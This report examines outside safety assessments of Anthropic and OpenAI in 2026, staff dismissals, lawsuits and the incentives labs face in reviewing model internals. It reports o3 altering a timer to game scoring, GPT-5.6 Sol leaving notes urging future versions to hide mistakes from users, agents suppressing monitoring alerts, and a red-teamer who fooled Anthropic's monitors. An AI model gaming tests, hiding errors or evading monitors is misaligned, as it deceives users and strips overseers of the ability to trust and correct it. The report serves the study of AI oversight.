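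METR also learned from talking to staff, partly because it questioned what they reported. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes informal polls in which employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a faster worker does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, if AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast but the other half is waiting for experiments, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast.

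Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Under the terms of this project, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much broader right than it has over METR's embedded team. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR's summary, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, mentions a table of the key evidence that shows which items METR could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are.

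METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the project. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. This gap is particularly important because another expert might have read the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. It accepted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

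Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but a company could also use it to hide almost any embarrassing detail of its research, and the public can't tell whether a redaction is for safety or to avoid embarrassment. A second evaluator with the same access could have checked METR's interpretation without publishing anything secret.

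### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

The three alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. In an open letter, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from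 speaking.

OpenAI denied this. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter mentioned and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also wrote that they were completing contracts with outside assessors and agreed with the letter about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

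Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because OpenAI considers the details a private employment matter. The company reached agreements with four assessors the following month, including METR, which counts against Balesni's fear about that relationship but doesn't settle why he lost his job. Whichever account is right, the dispute could affect the assessments, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. A company that has just dismissed people over sensitive information needs to make those limits unusually clear.

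### OpenAI brings in four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. At about the same time, California sued the company. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. A dash marks a term that is unclear.

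| Evaluator | Duration | Scope | Access to staff | Payment from the lab | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | Models, alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's for now | Yes | More limited rights than METR's |
| METR at Anthropic, study of research speed | 12 August to 29 October | How much AI speeds up research | Interviews | None | Lab could redact anything non-public |
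| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | – | Risks, incidents and practices | Much like a colleague's, with some topics excluded | None | No veto, and only narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models covertly work against the company | Staff OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | – | Two reports, with redaction of confidential information |
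| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Misbehaviour that tests and monitors missed | As agreed with OpenAI | None | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Model internals during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | – | Will publish some findings |

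Apollo has the most clearly defined question. Its team of six will examine four claims from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting the company's intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim matters for the others because, if a model can plan without leaving readable reasoning, finding no attempts in the records is only weak evidence that there were none.

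UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had recently found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training, advising its future versions to hide mistakes from users.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it may also make the most interesting remarks the hardest to publish, particularly as OpenAI can withhold records for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

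Transluce has the shortest assessment but has been the most open about its terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use, although these are likely to include the most capable ones. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disagreements directly to the committee, much as internal auditors can go directly to a company's board.

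On Brundage's scale, Transluce's six weeks would probably count as Level 1, with some of the access expected at Level 2. Apollo's four months and METR's team at Anthropic come closer to Level 2. None of these arrangements could reliably catch a company determined to deceive its evaluators, because in each case the company decides what at least some of the evaluators may see.

### Goodfire works for OpenAI's researchers

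Goodfire is the assessor most relevant to interpretability reviews. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the company's own software to analyse models' internals during training. OpenAI describes the work as monitoring training runs, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and improving alignment. It says the main audience is its own researchers.

That choice makes sense for this work. Suppose Goodfire saw that a pattern for recognising tests had become much stronger halfway through a training run. Engineers could look for the training tasks that had rewarded it, change them and see whether the pattern weakened. They would need the finding within days, along with details of the data and software that OpenAI would never publish. A public report six months later might help other labs but would be too late for that model.

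But helping to fix a model is different from giving an opinion on it, so Goodfire would sit in the first or second of Schuett's three lines, not in internal audit. If OpenAI later asked Goodfire whether the finished model was safe, Goodfire would partly be assessing its own repairs. OpenAI has also not said that Goodfire's results will go to whoever decides on the release, as they would in an interpretability review. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

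According to OpenAI, the other three assessors will mostly study outputs, written reasoning, training data and records. Public reports will therefore be based mainly on what the models write and do, while findings from inside the models go mainly to the engineers. Apollo or METR could narrow this gap by asking to see Goodfire's readings for the same training run. A reading that revealed a hidden motive would bear directly on Apollo's claim that OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning.

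Even so, the arrangement could help make interpretability routine at OpenAI. It brings in specialists who are hard to hire, and regular use during training would produce a record of which readings led to successful fixes and which were false alarms. Reviewers have lacked such a record, and it is uncertain how much of it Goodfire will publish.

### Whether the access is "employee-like"

Many safety researchers thought that OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation, which is likely to put off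 anyone with a complaint about a manager. None of the four assessors could read the company's Slack messages, where staff discuss problems.

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive models and tools its researchers use. OpenAI also said in its statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had also said in September that there were no such standards.

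The critics are right that OpenAI's assessors have less access than Altman had promised. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. The lack of standards explains why the terms differ between assessors, but not why they fall short of Altman's promise, especially as Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier. However, OpenAI's announcement describes a first phase, and Altman's pledge had set no date.

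Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. He took this as a sign that the company might be retreating to the accord, the weaker of the two promises, though he hoped the pilot would lead to the stronger pledge. He also credited OpenAI with choosing capable assessors when no law required it to have any.

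OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment and broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. If Transluce starts on time in early December, its six weeks will end in mid-January. Outsiders will then be able to compare its list of the requests OpenAI refused with Altman's promise.

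## What labs gain and lose by assessing themselves, 2023–2026

No American law required Anthropic or OpenAI to let outside evaluators in, so each company presumably expected to gain by doing so or lose by refusing. A lab makes a similar but smaller choice when it decides whether to add an interpretability review to its release checks.

### A decision rule

A lab that cares only about its own finances should adopt a review if

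p · d · L + B > C + D

Here p is the chance that a model has a serious flaw, d is the chance that this review finds the flaw when no other check would, and L is what the flaw would cost the lab after release. Their product is the loss the lab can expect to avoid. B is any reward from outsiders, such as extra sales. C is the cost of the review, and D is the cost of releasing the model later.

In an invented example, a model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and the review has a 25% chance of being the only check to find it. The flaw would cost the lab $400 million, so the review's expected saving is 0.02 × 0.25 × $400 million = $2 million. The table adds the other terms and changes one assumption at a time.

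| Situation | Expected gain | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals don't wait | $2M + $1M reward = $3M | $1M review + $5M delay = $6M | The lab skips the review |
| Rivals must do the same review | $3M | $1M review + $1M delay = $2M | The lab adopts it |
| Rivals don't wait, but skipping carries a 10% chance of a $30M penalty | $3M + $3M = $6M | $6M | The lab breaks even |

In the first case, the lab would skip even a free review, because it would lose more from the delay than it expects to gain from the review. If rivals have to wait too, the lab still gets its revenue later but loses far fewer customers. Anthropic made a related argument against pausing on its own when it revised its policy in February 2026.

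The penalty in the third case is much larger than some actual penalties. California can fine a lab at most $1 million for skipping a review that it promised in its framework. Even if the lab were certain to pay, its expected gain would rise only to $4 million, still $2 million too little. The European Union can fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million, so a 0.5% chance of paying the maximum would have an expected cost of €3 million.

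### Release deadlines

Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with OpenAI's o3 model, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That answer is reasonable for tests that software can run overnight, but less so for investigations where people have to interpret strange results.

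OpenAI (2025) reported in its system card that METR worked on o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days. METR tested earlier versions of the models and saw some of the company's internal results. In one programming task, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by altering the timer so that its program appeared implausibly fast. METR saw no sign that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but cautioned that the model's outputs might not reveal this. According to OpenAI's summary, detecting it reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning. More days with the same access might therefore not have helped much.

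Access improved over the following year. For GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) could also read the model's unedited chain of thought.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. The review did not lead METR to change any conclusions, but METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also argued that traditional pre-release tests could not establish whether models were learning to evade the company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

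A lab can avoid much of the cost of delay by separating the assessment from the launch. In *Progress Report March* (2026), METR describes its early 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as a template for periodic reviews of whole companies. METR considers such reviews much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at release. No product has to wait for them, so D is close to zero.

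The drawback is that a review can't stop a launch if the company doesn't wait for it. METR assessed the four companies in February and March and published its report in May, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7. An interpretability team could combine the two approaches by preparing its tools and trying them on earlier snapshots between launches, then running a short set of tests on the final model. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview shows the risk of leaving too little time for those final tests.

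### Staff time and secrets

The specialists' pay is the most visible part of C. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), Miles Brundage's non-profit for promoting outside audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That is about $930,000 per person, though the article doesn't specify the period or what else the money would cover. A leading lab probably loses more by taking these people away from other work, since the researchers who can review a model's internals are also the ones who could improve the tools or help fix the next model.

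Outside reviews also take staff time, and the results may be embarrassing. Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which was critical. Reuters reported that labs also worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. An internal review carries less of this risk but earns less trust, so B is likely to be smaller.

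Labs accept these costs partly because outsiders find things that staff miss. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots among the benefits, along with validating safety claims and building trust. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR reported that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, so Anthropic learned about the weakness from someone who was trying to help. A current model would have found the same thing very hard, because the researcher's notes would have given the plan away almost immediately if the monitors had covered them too.

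### Customers and insurers

Brundage expects market pressure to lead to audits even without a legal requirement. According to The Decoder, he thinks large companies might insist on an audit before using a model in critical work. Similarly, many business software suppliers already pay accountants for a SOC 2 report on their security controls, mainly because customers ask for one.

The comparison is encouraging for audits in general but less so for interpretability reviews. A bank that buys software understands what it would lose if thieves stole its customers' data, and its own security staff can read the accountants' report. Few buyers could tell a good interpretability review from a poor one. Buyers might reasonably prefer a contract that makes the lab pay for failures, which would increase L without specifying how the lab should prevent them. They are more likely to request a general safety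 audit, which would include interpretability only if auditors came to think it necessary.

Brundage also expects insurers to demand independent evaluations from labs and from businesses that rely heavily on AI. "Insurance moves fast," he said. Boiler insurers did bring regular inspection to factories, but they had frequent explosions to learn from. Brundage himself wants more audits, and one of his institute's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, has a stake in insuring AI.

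Insurance can weaken the case for a review. If an insurer agreed to pay $300 million of the $400 million loss in the example whether or not the lab did the review, the lab's own loss would fall to $100 million, and the expected saving from the review would drop from $2 million to $500,000. To restore the incentive, the insurer would have to make the review a condition of cover or offer a large enough discount for it. It could do either sensibly only if it knew how much the review reduced claims. The insurer could also refuse to cover AI failures, which would leave the lab with the whole loss.

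### Investors and a stock-market listing

Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when METR studied its research, according to ETV Bharat. Investors might well value an outside opinion on a company whose main product is hard to assess. The listing may not have prompted the work, however, as co-founder Sam McCandlish said it began earlier in the year because the company expected AI progress to keep accelerating. He also gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for Anthropic's redactions. Investors have an interest in that secrecy too, since rivals could use the information.

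The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to maintain controls over financial reporting, but these controls do not cover model safety. An auditor might check that a lab records a customer's payment in the right quarter and that nobody can approve their own expenses, and the lab could pass without ever examining a model's internals.

Going public can indirectly affect how a lab assesses itself, because a listed company must not mislead investors about important risks. A lab that falsely told shareholders it reviewed every model's internals could face a lawsuit if its share price fell when the truth came out. It could reduce that risk by doing the reviews or by describing them more vaguely. Public investors also watch quarterly results, which could make delaying a release more expensive than when the lab was private.

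### What employees can demand

Employees at leading AI companies have donated to Brundage's institute. According to The Decoder, he described them as "people who know where the bodies are buried" and who want more accountability. Their donations show that some insiders want more outside checking than their employers have chosen to commission, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

Staff can put pressure on a lab because good researchers are hard to replace. If skipping a review made one experienced researcher leave, and replacing that person cost $3 million in recruitment and lost work, the lab in the first case would break even by doing the review. The threat of leaving is less convincing if other labs are no more careful, since the researcher would have nowhere better to go. OpenAI's three dismissals in the autumn, whatever the reason for them, may also have made staff there more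 cautious about complaining.

Employees don't all want the same thing. Many own shares in their company, and a late release could cost them money, particularly just before a stock-market listing. Product teams want to launch what they have built. Interpretability researchers stand to benefit from interpretability reviews, so managers may discount their advice to conduct them even when it is right.

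### California and the Federal Trade Commission

Labs can be sued over how they test their models, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI of 16 November 2026 shows. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this endangered the public and amounted to an unfair business practice. The Attorney General's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI told US media that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

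California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted each of about 80 reported incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe only $200,000. Reaching the $30 million in the example would take 12,000 violations, which is conceivable if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers.

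The other remedies could be much more expensive. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants the court to order the company to change its practices. An order to change practices could delay future models far longer than a review would have.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating AI companies. A senior official told ABC News, in *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), that the FTC was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The agency later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

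With both sets of documents, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Even if it finds none, the companies' lawyers and safety staff will have spent time responding to the investigation.

### Written findings as evidence

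A lab's lawyer might reasonably worry about the written record an interpretability review creates. In its lawsuit, California is using OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The count of more than 80 incidents came from the company, according to International Business Times UK. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. Both could help the state argue that OpenAI knew about the danger.

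OpenAI relies on some of the same material in its defence. Its spokesman cited the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the attack and the safeguards it had strengthened. The state also complains of a lack of transparency and of detailed questions left unanswered, so writing less might not have kept the company out of court.

A lab's response to a finding probably matters more than whether it recorded the finding. Suppose a review reveals that a model hides its mistakes from users. If the lab retrains the model, tests it again and records both steps, the documents are good evidence of care. If the lab releases the model unchanged and advertises it as honest, the same review becomes evidence that the lab misled customers. A lab that never looked can say it didn't know, but the state can answer that the lab should have checked, especially if its rivals did.

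A lab that expects to release on time whatever a review finds has a financial reason to skip the review, because it would prevent no losses and could make the lab's legal position worse. A lab that intends to fix what it finds has much less to fear. This difference is particularly important for interpretability. Hugging Face could report an attack as an outside victim, but a model's internal state has no outside victim to report it, so if the lab doesn't look, perhaps nobody will ever know what it would have found.

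Companies sometimes have lawyers direct sensitive investigations to keep communications about legal advice out of court. This legal privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, and it can make an assessment less useful, because lawyers may restrict who reads the findings and exclude engineers who could act on them. Anthropic's agreement with METR excludes legally privileged information, so METR, the evaluator with the best access, could be unable to see a review run through the company's lawyers.

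Lawmakers can make self-assessment less risky by reducing penalties for companies that report and correct their own problems, as American environmental regulators did for factories. If California wins without giving OpenAI any credit for its disclosures, other labs may conclude that they should put less in writing. A decision that focused on the company's safeguards and the accuracy of its public statements would give labs more reason to check their models and fix the problems they find.

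### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts only the lab's own losses. Suppose the flaw in the example would also cost other people $1.6 billion that the lab never has to pay. The total harm would be $2 billion, and the review would prevent an expected 0.02 × 0.25 × $2 billion = $10 million of it. That exceeds the review's $6 million cost, so society would benefit even though the lab would lose money. Making the lab liable for all the harm would make the review worthwhile for the lab too, but only if victims could trace the harm to the model and the lab could afford to pay.

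The probabilities are also mostly guesses. If p were 5% instead of 2%, the lab would break even in the first case, and nobody can yet measure the difference. Two honest managers could therefore reach opposite decisions, and one who wanted to launch on time could easily choose a number that justified doing so. Experience won't necessarily make the guesses better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A manager seeing the same results might lower p and cut the review.

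Staff members' strong beliefs about safety can also lead to a decision that the rule would not predict. Some people at AI labs would do a review at a loss because they believe an unsafe model could kill people. Others may see a fast release as safer because they think their own lab is the most careful and a delay would help a more reckless competitor.
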